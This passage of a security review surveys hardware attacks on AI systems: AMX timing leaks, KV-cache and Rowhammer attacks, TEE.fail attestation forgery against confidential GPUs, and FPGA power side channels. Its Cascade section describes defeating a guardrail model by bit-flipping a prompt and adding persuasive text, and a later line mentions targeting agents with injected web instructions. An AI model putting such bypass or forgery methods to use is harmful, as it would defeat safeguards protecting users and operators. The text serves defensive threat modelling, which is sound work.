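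The delay becomes a privacy problem when a model's use of AMX depends on its input. Some models save time by stopping early if they are already confident of the answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so an early exit suggests that the input was in the training data. The attacker gives the model a record and then times an AMX multiplication of their own on the same core, without needing to see the model's answer. The delay shows how recently the model used the unit, and therefore whether it stopped early.

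The researchers tested this on a Xeon Gold 5420+ with a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. The attack classified 81% of records correctly. It recognized 78% of the training records and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. The paper also reports that 89% of flagged records were training data (the attack's precision), but that figure depends on the share of training records among the candidates. With only 100 training records among 10,000 candidates, as in the earlier example, precision would be below 5%.

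GATEBLEED can also reveal which expert a model chose. With two experts, it identified the chosen one every time when their depths differed by at least eight layers, 69% of the time when they differed by three, and no more often than guessing would when they differed by two. This result probably doesn't apply to widely used models such as Mixtral, because their experts are all the same size.

The attack requires running code on the same CPU core as the model and submitting records to it. The model must also use AMX and stop early on some inputs. Kalyanapu and colleagues note that Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba have used such adaptive networks in products, but a standard language model runs every layer for every token.

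Intel confirmed the findings, and in June 2024 the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update that blocks the versions with the longest delays. Always keeping AMX awake would remove the leak but use up to 12% more power. Keeping it in its deepest sleep state between operations would make programs up to 35% slower. The researchers prefer resetting the unit whenever the core switches between programs, which uses 2 to 12% more power.

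Differential privacy is a training method that limits the influence of any single record. It doesn't hide the timing, but it limits how much a model's confidence, and hence its decision to stop early, can depend on whether a record was in the training data. The paper's claim that differential privacy doesn't help therefore seems too strong.

The delays are visible even when AMX runs inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, says nobody has systematically studied side channels specific to language models in such environments.

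### What survives the network

A user who only sends queries can time the answers, but those times include every delay on the network. Suppose two kinds of answer differ by *d* in average response time, and random delays have a standard deviation of σ. To tell them apart with about 1% error, the attacker has to average roughly

(4.7 × σ / *d*)²

responses. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured a σ of about 30,000 cycles between two machines one network hop apart. By this formula, a 20,000-cycle AMX delay needs about 50 responses. A delay of 150 cycles, typical of an older power-gated unit in Intel's CPUs, needs almost 900,000.

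The network experiment fits this pattern, although it needed hundreds of responses per bit. It used the AMX delay to read memory through Spectre, a flaw in which a processor briefly runs instructions it should have skipped. The attack read one bit every 15 seconds, so a 128-bit key would take about half an hour and a 6 kB prompt more than eight days. The older unit was practically useless on the same network. The attack also needed a suitable weakness in the server's own code. The 81% result on training data came from an attacker on the same core, not from this network test.

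An attacker working over the internet needs many more responses. If delays vary by one millisecond, the formula gives over 200,000 for each yes-or-no answer.

Batching causes a further problem because a server that handles many requests together rarely leaves its accelerator idle long enough to power down. A lightly loaded server that handles one request at a time may not use AMX at all. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that ggml, a popular library for running language models, uses AMX only for batches of more than one.

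Leaks from serving software survive much better because the time differences are larger. One way to recognize them is to check whether they would remain if the same software ran on a different chip. For example, a model that skips half its layers answers sooner on any hardware. Many services also keep the KV cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. If different users share this cache, an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. The operator can stop this without changing the hardware by giving each customer a separate cache.

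*Time Will Tell* describes a leak that exists even without a shared cache. Models write one token at a time, so the response time reveals the length of the answer, which can reveal something about the question. To use this against another user, the attacker has to watch that user's network traffic. This attacker does more than send queries, so a threat model should list them separately.

### Could a prompt flip bits in memory?

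Some researchers have suggested that an attacker could cause Rowhammer faults by sending prompts. A 2024 review, *A Systems Perspective on Compound AI Threats and Countermeasures*, describes an example in which a malicious prompt triggers a bug in a software library, the bug makes the server access certain memory rows repeatedly, and the resulting bit flips change the model's weights. The review presents this as an illustration and doesn't test it.

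The attacker needs the bug for this chain because Rowhammer requires rapid access to chosen DRAM rows, and a prompt barely affects the order in which a model reads its weights. A prompt that repeats one word makes the model look up the same entry many times, but the cache would normally answer those requests without reaching the DRAM. If the bug lets the attacker run code, they can then launch the memory attack as a co-tenant.

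Two years later, several of the same researchers built a more detailed attack chain in *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026). The target is a chatbot with two safeguards, a query enhancer that rewrites prompts and a guardrail model that blocks harmful ones. The attacker crashes the enhancer, flips a bit in the guardrail's copy of the prompt so that it looks harmless, and adds text that persuades the main model to answer.

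| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The attacker's code runs on the same machine as the guardrail | Assumed |
| The enhancer crashes and the service skips it | Based on known software flaws, with no success rate |
| Rowhammer flips the right bit | Assumed to work 97.3% of the time, a figure from an earlier paper |
| The guardrail approves the altered prompt | Tested: 72 to 94%, depending on what the attacker changes |
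| The main model gives a harmful answer | Tested: 82% |

Banerjee and colleagues multiply the last three rates to get an overall success rate of up to 75% (0.973 × 0.94 × 0.82). The result depends heavily on the Rowhammer figure, which they did not measure on this system. If the right bit flipped only one time in ten, the overall rate would be about 8%. Even that may be too high, because the prompt stays in the guardrail's memory only briefly and GPUBreach took about three hours to find each usable flip.

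*Cascade* shows that one flipped bit can mislead a guardrail, but its attacker also runs code on the same machine, so it doesn't show that a user can flip that bit just by sending prompts. A threat model for query-only users can therefore leave out Rowhammer, as long as it includes software bugs that let those users run code.

### What each attacker gains

A rival developer gains little from these attacks. The classifiers recognize only models that the attacker has already run, so they might confirm that a company uses Llama but can't reveal an unpublished architecture. The layer dimensions that Leaky DNN recovers would be more useful, but they are far from enough to build a working copy.

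A saboteur who learns which openly published model the victim runs can get its weights and use them to plan precise bit flips. An attacker who wants to trick an AI agent with malicious instructions on a web page could use Fu and colleagues' attack to find agents that act without asking for approval.

An attacker who learns only the lengths of a prompt and its answer can roughly guess the task. For example, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary. The keywords that *SLAC* recovered are far more valuable, but to get them the attacker needs a program on the victim's own computer.

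Testing whether records were in a model's training data is more useful to someone with many records than to someone with one. An insurer checking a single patient's record would have to accept GATEBLEED's 16% false-alarm rate. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book could test 100 passages. The attack should flag about 78 if all of them were in the training data and about 16 if none were. A count near 78 would be strong evidence that the company used the book, if those error rates held for that model and that kind of text. But the author would need to run code on the same CPU core as the company's model, and a court order for the company's training records may be easier to get.

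## Data-center servers: operators and intruders with physical access

An attacker who runs a server or can open its case doesn't need to share a GPU with the victim. Confidential computing is supposed to stop that attacker from reading the model's weights and users' prompts, but its designers planned for only some kinds of physical access. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could exploit one of the kinds their design excluded for less than $1,000.

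### What NVIDIA's protection covers

NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, NVIDIA extends the CPU makers' threat model. That model already assumes that the attacker controls the server's firmware, its operating system and the devices plugged into it. NVIDIA adds attacks on the GPU and its PCIe link.

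The table combines their account with *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), which examines what the CPU makers promise about physical attacks.

| What someone at the server might do | In scope? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Read or alter PCIe traffic | Yes | Encryption between the virtual machine and the GPU |
| Send old messages again | Yes | A counter that changes with every message |
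| Install altered firmware on the GPU | Yes | The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed |
| Read GPU memory from the host | Yes | A firewall inside the GPU |
| Chill or remove the server's memory modules and read them | Yes | The CPU's memory encryption |
| Fit an interposer to a memory slot | No | The security of the building |
| Open the GPU's package and probe the HBM | No | Difficulty, and the security of the building |
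| Switch the server off | No | The customer's contract |

Most of these protections depend on the virtual machine being secure. It holds the weights before they go to the GPU, has full rights to configure the GPU, and shares encryption keys with it. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

An operator may be able to read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports without opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack in which malicious firmware does not lock the settings that route memory traffic, which lets the operator do both. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted, so its protections were meant to stop this attack.

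### What the H100 experiments found

Gu and colleagues used a server with two AMD CPUs and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential virtual machine. They first checked how much of the GPU's register area the host could still read. Registers are small storage cells at fixed addresses that software uses to configure the GPU. The group read the whole 16 MB area in 4-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value with confidential mode off, compared with only 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA hasn't published what those 1,042 fields do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them visible is harmless.

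The researchers then followed six routes that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Route | What an operator could learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Headers and queue positions, but not contents; might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Roughly how large a transfer is, from how long it takes |
| Reports of memory errors | That an error occurred |
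| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Part of the queue that sets up the protected channels; the GPU rejects altered commands |
| Erasing freed memory | The erase commands, which the GPU also checks; might forge the "finished" signal |
| CUDA traffic, including weights and prompts | Unknown |

(CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs.)

The timing leak revealed transfer size only coarsely. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, but timing did not distinguish the smaller sizes from one another. Like the timing attacks between co-tenants, these leaks reveal the kind of work being done rather than the data itself. The tampering is potentially more serious because dropped or repeated commands could disturb a computation, but the group did not show that tampering changed a model's answers.

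The last row matters most for AI companies but has the weakest evidence. NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could see it request encryption keys but could not follow the data. They call their description of how it protects weights and prompts reasoned speculation. They found no leak of a model's contents in their experiments, but they didn't verify the route those contents take. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

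For models too large for one H100, NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns several H100s to one confidential virtual machine. This mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, so protecting against someone who could tap the links or switches between the GPUs requires Blackwell instead.

### Why HBM usually counts as safe

NVIDIA trusts everything inside the GPU's package, including HBM, which holds data unencrypted. HBM has no exposed wires or removable modules, so someone with physical access to the server can't attach an interposer to it, or unplug it and read it in another machine.

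The attacker's remaining option is to open the package, which is likely to destroy the chip. HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so to steal weights this way, the attacker would have to open the package and attach probes while the GPU keeps running the victim's model. Practicing on spare GPUs would help with the technique, but the spares don't contain the victim's weights.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the secret key that NVIDIA burned into each H100 during manufacture, which survives without power. An attacker could destroy the GPU while extracting the key and still use the key to sign false reports in that GPU's name. No such attack has been published, and one would probably take a state's resources. But a threat model that excludes package attacks because they ruin the chip should specify whether the exclusion covers attacks on the memory or on the key.

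The package also doesn't prevent attackers from using Rowhammer or measuring the chip's power use from outside. The exclusion doesn't apply to workstation cards with GDDR memory, because their memory chips sit on the board with exposed wiring.

### How TEE.fail works

The server's own memory is much easier to reach because it sits in removable modules. The CPU encrypts it, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that the encrypted traffic is still useful to an eavesdropper. The attack, made public on October 28, 2025, uses an interposer that records traffic to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

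The weakness is that Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption. What the interposer sees can be written as

ciphertext = *E*(key, address, data).

This formula has no input that changes with every write, so if the CPU stores the same data at the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. Without decrypting anything, a listener can tell when a value repeats at an address and, with enough knowledge of the program, work out what the value is.

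Digital signatures give the attacker that knowledge. To sign something, the CPU does a calculation with a secret number, taking a few bits at a time and looking up each group in a small table whose contents aren't secret. If the CPU takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. The attacker records the ciphertexts while the CPU fills the table, and later matches each lookup to its entry, which reveals four bits. Anyone who knows the whole number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature to do this.

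All of an Intel machine's attestation reports depend on the recovered key, both for TDX and SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs. An attacker with the key could sign any report on any computer and make it appear to come from a fully updated, trusted machine.

This attack works even on models too large to copy easily from memory. The interposer captured traffic from only one of at least 16 memory channels, so copying a terabyte of weights through it would be slow and incomplete. The attacker needs only a 256-bit key, because a customer who believes the forged report then sends the weights voluntarily.

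### What access the attack needs

The attacker has to fit the interposer and alter the server's operating system. The interposer captures traffic on only one channel, so the altered system has to place the data of interest there and pause the protected program at the right moments. The server's owner can do both. A technician who can open the case but has no administrator rights can't alter the operating system, and a remote hacker with full control of the software can't fit the interposer.

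Earlier work put the cost of listening to a memory bus at around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on secondhand equipment, which is within the budget of RAND's lowest level of attacker. Two reports give different times for the attack, either of which would fit into a maintenance visit. Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* gives three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, gives about 15.

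However, the attacker doesn't have to touch the victim's server, because a key stolen from any suitable Intel machine, including one in the attacker's home, can sign reports that look as trustworthy as those from a guarded data center.

### From a forged CPU report to the GPU

A customer's software checks the GPU from inside the confidential virtual machine. If that virtual machine is a fake, the check means nothing. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. An operator can deceive the customer in four steps:

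1. The operator starts an ordinary virtual machine and uses the stolen key to forge a report that it is a confidential one.
2. The operator requests a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer and presents it as their own.
3. The customer checks both reports, finds them valid and sends the data.
4. The work runs without protection, where the operator can read it.

In the experiment, a programming notebook and a language-model chat interface both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without a TEE.

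The article that Briefly quotes says that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers. That is a fair description of the result for customers, but the researchers did not steal an NVIDIA key or break the GPU's encryption. The borrowed GPU's report about itself was accurate. Replacing the GPU's keys therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because there would still be no reliable evidence that the GPU and the virtual machine belong together. Intel (2026) now offers a service that checks a virtual machine and its H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure, but a CPU report signed with a stolen key would probably still pass unless Intel knew about the theft and had revoked the key.

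AMD's servers fared somewhat better. On the latest generation, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads it from the wires. The published attack yields the secrets of one virtual machine rather than the ability to impersonate any machine. By contrast, Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor*, a proposal for countering such attacks, that the attestation key itself is exposed on machines that keep it in main memory, and names Intel's two technologies as examples.

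### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, also appeared in 2025. WireTap, by the same group, became public on September 30 and works like TEE.fail, but on the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM, by researchers in Belgium and Britain, uses an interposer that interferes with the traffic instead of just recording it. Sakurai explains that the interposer maps several memory addresses to one physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the CPU doesn't associate with the victim.

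| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Interposer | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic |
| Intel server CPUs affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| What it yields | SGX attestation keys | Secrets from protected memory | SGX and TDX attestation keys; keys from AMD virtual machines |

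Intel's notice on the attacks is the source for the Xeon generations. TEE.fail matters most for GPUs because NVIDIA's protection needs a confidential virtual machine. Intel chips provide these through TDX, which started with the fourth generation, according to the Ritual employee's post. WireTap didn't reach that generation.

### Who is right about scope

Neither CPU maker plans to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice issued the day the attack became public, maintains that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and rules out mitigations. AMD gave the same answer to an earlier report about redirected memory addresses.

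The companies have a fair case. They had published the exclusion before the attack, so customers who read the documents would have known about it. They also gave up stronger encryption in order to protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 MB. The server version can protect 1 TB. Intel told the researchers that no update can change the encryption in chips it has already sold, so the affected servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

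Chuang and colleagues reply that many customers buy TEEs because they don't trust the operator. Their examples include blockchain networks that let any machine with a valid attestation join, wherever it is. One of these, Secret, had a market value of $57 million. BuilderNet, another service they attacked, handles millions of dollars in transactions every month. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page also lists training proprietary AI models as a use. Projects of this kind had often played down physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, but a $1,000 kit is enough to carry one out.

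The vendors' threat model assumes that the operator may attack through software but won't tamper with the hardware. That makes sense when different people control the two. A hacked or bribed administrator who works remotely can't fit an interposer, and confidential computing does protect against that person. The assumption makes much less sense when one company, or one stranger with a server at home, controls both. Customers who need protection from the operator as a whole don't get it from today's CPUs.

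In a remark quoted in the Ritual employee's post, Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, gave it the more modest purpose of "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". On this view, the customer still trusts the provider, but the provider can answer a government's demand for data by pointing out that it doesn't have the keys. The post warns that a government could instead order the provider to tamper with the software around the virtual machine.

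The wording of the exclusions is also ambiguous. Rezabek and colleagues write that TEEs defend against passive physical attacks but not active ones, and they count interposers as active. In its notice, Intel calls the TEE.fail device a "passive interposer" because it only observes traffic. A threat model with only the phrase "passive physical attacks are in scope" could therefore be read as including or excluding TEE.fail, so it is clearer to name the device.

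A vendor may still mitigate an attack that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the company's threat model, but AMD began releasing mitigations in December 2025. AMD could address this attack by changing firmware, whereas the memory encryption is part of the chip.

### The SL5 Standard's answer

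The strongest demand for better hardware comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, data-center operators and security specialists. Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's term for defenses that could plausibly stop the most capable states' top-priority operations. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) states that commercial threat models for accelerators exclude physical attacks. This is slightly too broad, since NVIDIA accounts for PCIe snooping, but it is true of attacks that require opening a package or fitting an interposer.

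The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds unencrypted data, which would include the compute cores and the HBM. The chip should detect an attempt to open it and might respond by erasing its contents. The draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each organization.

Their other hardware demand, which bears directly on TEE.fail, is that the accelerator itself control what the host can read and prove its identity to the customer without the host's help. They say memory isolation on Blackwell still depends on the CPU's TEE. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the customer does not have to trust the CPU. With a chip like that, a customer could encrypt the weights so that only the accelerator could decrypt them, and a forged CPU report would not help the operator.

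Owners cannot add such features to GPUs that are already installed. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029 and warns that chipmakers need years to develop the features. Its draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators by then as an open question. Until they are available, the building has to provide the physical security.

### Guarded buildings

Large cloud providers guard their sites well. The Ritual employee's post describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The post calls an interposer attack "loud" because someone has to bring in equipment, install it on a live system and retrieve the data, and several people might notice. Servers normally have to be off to change a memory module, so the attack should also leave an unexplained interruption in the logs. An operator can treat every such interruption as possible tampering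 and inspect the machine.

An alarm alone may not stop an attack. The SL5 draft borrows its rules from US government facilities for secret material, where guards have to respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores the material. An attack that takes 3 to 15 minutes could be over before they arrive if the equipment were already in place. Employees with a valid badge don't set off an alarm, so the draft requires two cleared people in the room at all times to keep a bribed technician from working alone.

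The draft also calls for hardware that caps the rate of outgoing data, the kind of defense Anthropic uses to protect its weights. Any cap loose enough for normal use would still let a stolen 32-byte key through.

Guards protect a server from outsiders and, with the two-person rule, from an insider acting alone, but they can't protect a customer from the operator that employs them. Most companies that rent from a major provider can accept this gap, because the provider would risk its whole business by attacking its customers. Customers of an unknown operator don't have that assurance.

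### Proving where a machine stands

Guards are of no use to a customer who can't tell whether their virtual machine is in the guarded building. Attestation reports don't include the server's location, but several groups have proposed ways to add it.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the CPU's report with one from the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in many servers that records what software the machine started with and signs the record. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's key, and the customer checks that both reports describe the same start-up on the same machine. The researchers built this on Google Cloud with TDX. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks some of the measurements it needs.

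Sakurai's TEE Anchor is simpler. Every CPU that supports a TEE has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation report or in the manufacturer's certificate. The organization that runs the server signs a certificate for that identifier, and the customer checks that the identifiers match. This should stop an attacker from using a key stolen from a home server, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, and no data-center operator has signed a certificate for that chip. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX.

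| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rezabek and colleagues' design | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses and 300 to 550 milliseconds |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organizations, through a shared register | Registration can need witnesses on site and a majority vote |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Covers only Intel's TEEs |
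| TEE Anchor | Any organization | The customer has to trust that organization's security |

The limitations listed for the other schemes are Sakurai's assessment, and Sakurai has a competing design. The limitation in the last row applies to all four schemes to some extent, since each relies on someone outside the chip to report truthfully about the building.

All four provide assurance about the CPU rather than the GPU. That is probably enough to stop the borrowed-GPU-report attack, which worked only because the virtual machine was fake. If the CPU's report is genuine, the customer's software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU and establishes encryption keys with it directly.

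None of the schemes can detect an interposer, so the certificates stay valid if the operator of a certified data center installs one or fails to stop an employee from doing so. Sakurai excludes this attacker from the threat model, and Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a disinterested third party that would lose too much by allowing an attack. The schemes are also vulnerable if someone who had the server before its current owner, such as a reseller, extracted its key. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's identity when it arrives, which Intel's hardware allows.

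Cloud providers already offer parts of this. Rezabek (2026) reports that Microsoft Azure issues signed tokens after checking a TEE, and that Google signs certificates for the virtual TPMs in its cloud. A customer who relies on either should check that it is tied to the CPU's own report. According to the Ritual employee's post, Google's TDX reports contained nothing to distinguish a machine in its data centers from one in a basement, though work on this was under way.

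Location proofs are therefore most useful to a customer who trusts a hosting company but uses it through an intermediary, such as a startup that says it runs its service on a major cloud. The proofs let the customer check this claim, which they otherwise couldn't verify. They don't help a customer whose threat model includes the hosting company itself.

### RAND's secure inference data centers

A customer that rents servers can move to a purpose-built facility instead. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for such facilities, which would run finished models and are meant to withstand attacks by the most advanced states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. For the most important components, engineers would use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs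 that a design behaves as specified.

RAND says such a facility can be built today with proven technology, while the SL5 Task Force doubts that the accelerators it wants will be ready by 2029. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND's facility only runs models that are already trained, with fixed software, limited connections and few people allowed inside. The SL5 draft also has to accommodate training and daily research, which require far more code, people and data to move in and out.

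The same restrictions make RAND's design unsuitable for most commercial services, such as a chatbot that gets weekly updates and serves millions of people over the internet. An AI company could still keep a copy of its most sensitive model in such a facility and run less valuable models on ordinary servers. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that it would stop a leading state remains untested.

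## Cloud FPGAs: attackers who program the same chip

Customers load circuits onto an FPGA rather than programs. An attacker who shared the chip with a victim could therefore build a voltage sensor beside the victim's neural network, or a circuit that wastes power to make the victim's calculations fail. Researchers have demonstrated both on real chips, but they put the attacker and the victim on the same chip themselves. A real attacker would need a cloud provider to do that.

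### How one circuit can measure another

All the circuits on an FPGA draw current through the same power distribution network, the wiring that carries the supply voltage across the chip. The survey *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022) gives the resulting voltage drop as

*V* = *I* × *Z*,

where *I* is the current and *Z* is the network's impedance (its resistance to a changing current). When the victim's circuit draws more current, the voltage falls slightly for its neighbors too, and their signals travel more slowly. The attacker can therefore estimate the victim's power use by timing a signal in their own circuit.

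*Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, by Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues, describes two sensors that work this way. A ring oscillator is a loop of inverters whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1, and the attacker counts the flips. It is simple to build but slow to produce each reading. A time-to-digital converter (TDC) sends a signal down a chain of delay elements and records how far it gets within one clock cycle. It is fast enough to follow a neural network's calculations, but the attacker has to place and calibrate the chain carefully.

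*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) reports that the power draw mostly follows the Hamming weight of a pixel, which is how many of its bits are 1. The brightness values 127 (01111111 in binary) and 128 (10000000) look almost identical to a person, but their Hamming weights are 7 and 1. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible values but only nine possible Hamming weights, so even a perfect measurement of Hamming weight misses much of the information in the image.

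### Recovering the victim's images

Most of these attacks target the network's first layer, because it processes the original image. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020), by Moini and colleagues, attacked a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and whose weights are all +1 or −1. The strokes of the digit caused larger voltage drops than the dark background pixels did, so the attacker could redraw the digit. The correlation between the original and the recovered image reached 79% on the researchers' own boards and 72% on F1, the FPGA service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered at the time.

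According to Gnad and colleagues, the researchers averaged 6,000 runs to get a clear image on F1. Averaging that many runs reduces independent noise by a factor of about 77 (√6,000). The victim had to process the same image every time, but a user normally sends an image only once. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), another survey, adds that the attacker knew the network's architecture and weights, and that the sensor had to be right next to the victim's circuit.

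Etim and colleagues tried the attack on 224 × 224-pixel color photographs, using a small PYNQ-Z2 board. Their sensor took 1,048,576 readings for each half of an image, or about 42 per pixel. They converted the readings to Hamming weights and gave the result to image classifiers, which they had trained on 1.28 million photographs converted in the same way. The classifiers had to choose among 1,000 categories.

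At least one of the five classifiers recognized each of the six high-contrast test images, but none recognized any of the three low-contrast ones. A real attacker wouldn't know which classifier to believe. The best single classifier was right on four of the nine images, which is far better than guessing, though nine images are too few to estimate a success rate. When the researchers calculated the Hamming weights in software instead of measuring them, the classifiers were right on 59 to 74% of 50,000 images, which shows what an attacker could achieve with perfect measurements.

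The paper also includes full-color reconstructions, which can make the leak look worse than it is. If the victim processes red, green and blue at the same time, the attacker recovers only a grayscale image, and AI software then adds plausible colors. Etim and colleagues found that the added color did not make the images more faithful to the originals on average.

They are open about how much they simplified the test:

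| | In the experiment | On a working cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's clock speed | 25 MHz | Typically 100 to 300 MHz |
| Power signal | Amplified by the researchers | Not amplified |
| Other activity on the chip | None | The rest of the network, and perhaps other tenants |
| Victim's circuit design | Known | Known if public, otherwise the attacker has to work it out |
| Runs per image | At least two | Usually one |

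Clock speed alone makes a large difference. Their 50 MHz sensor took two readings per cycle of the victim's clock, but if the victim ran at 300 MHz, it would take one every six cycles. Faster sensors exist, and the researchers leave open whether these could compensate.

An attacker needs less detail to recover the architecture. *DeepStrike* (Luo, Gongye and colleagues, 2021) ran three layers in a row and found that convolutional layers disturbed the voltage much more than a pooling layer, which shrinks the data. The readings returned to normal between layers. An attacker could therefore tell when each layer starts, how long it lasts and probably what type it is, without knowing the network in advance.

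The victim can reduce the leak without new hardware. Gnad and colleagues repeated an earlier attack on handwritten digits, then retrained the victim's network so that its power use varied less with the input. The share of recovered digits that a classifier could recognize fell from 66% to 22%, compared with 10% for guessing. The network lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Changing the images works less well. Etim and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a nearby one that had a different Hamming weight. Even the mildest version cut one victim network's accuracy from 72% to 29%, while the accuracy of an attacker using the same type of network fell only from 64% to 61%.

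### Causing errors with a sudden power draw

The shared power supply also lets an attacker inject faults. A large circuit that suddenly switches on lowers the voltage across the chip, so some of the victim's signals arrive too late.

Luo and colleagues combined a TDC sensor with a power-wasting circuit that took up 15% of the logic on a PYNQ-Z1 board. They attacked LeNet-5, a small network that recognized handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. When the sensor's readings showed that a chosen layer had started, the attacker's circuit switched on repeatedly for 10 nanoseconds at a time. About 4,500 of these pulses during the second convolutional layer cut the accuracy to roughly 82%. Pulses at random moments lowered accuracy less. The attacker had no access to the network's design, inputs or outputs.

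This attack is much weaker than the Rowhammer attack in which a single flipped bit ruined an image classifier on a GPU. The strikes disturb calculations rather than stored weights, so accuracy should recover once they stop. The attacker also can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. *Deep-Dup* (2020) proposes a power-wasting attack that can aim for particular errors, which would be more useful to a fraudster. Etim and colleagues note that larger cloud FPGAs have more elaborate power supplies, so they may respond differently to either attack.

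### Whether anyone sells shared FPGAs

AWS does not appear to sell FPGAs shared between customers. Its current service, F2, offers virtual machines with one, two or eight whole FPGAs, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*. AWS divides each chip into one part for its own management circuits and one for the customer's design, with no part for a second customer. Etim and colleagues also say that F2 assigns each FPGA to one tenant at a time.

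The evidence for providers other than AWS is less direct. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) states that cloud vendors generally assign an FPGA to one user at a time and that sharing one between users has only been proposed. Anyone renting from another provider would need to check its current documents to confirm this.

The F1 experiments don't contradict this, because Moini and colleagues loaded both the victim's circuit and the sensor onto an FPGA they had rented. They showed that the sensor works on a commercial chip, but not that it can read another customer's data. AWS scheduled F1 for retirement on December 20, 2025, so even the physical results would need repeating on F2's newer chips.

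### What customers still share when they rent a whole FPGA

Renting a whole FPGA keeps other customers' sensors off the chip while the victim's circuit runs. But the FPGAs in one server still share other hardware, and the next customer gets the same chip.

| What customers share | What researchers showed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe links, at the same time | Hidden messages between virtual machines, and signs of what neighbors are doing | AWS F1 |
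| Memory on the board, one after another | Data left by the previous user | Open Cloud Testbed, a research cloud |
| The chip's transistors, one after another | Traces of values that stayed unchanged for hours | AWS F1 |

Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer, in *Cross-VM Information Leaks in FPGA-Accelerated Cloud Environments*, tested the PCIe links. An F1 server had eight FPGAs in two groups of four, and heavy traffic to one FPGA slowed the others in its group. By switching this traffic on and off, one virtual machine sent data to another at up to 2 kilobits per second with 97% accuracy. The channel also worked between two users' accounts. At that speed, malicious software inside the victim's virtual machine could send out a 6 kB prompt in 24 seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take about 127 years.

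Without such software, the attacker learns only what kind of work a neighbor is doing and when. The researchers often filled a whole group with their own virtual machines within minutes by renting ten at once, but getting a machine next to a particular victim's would be harder.

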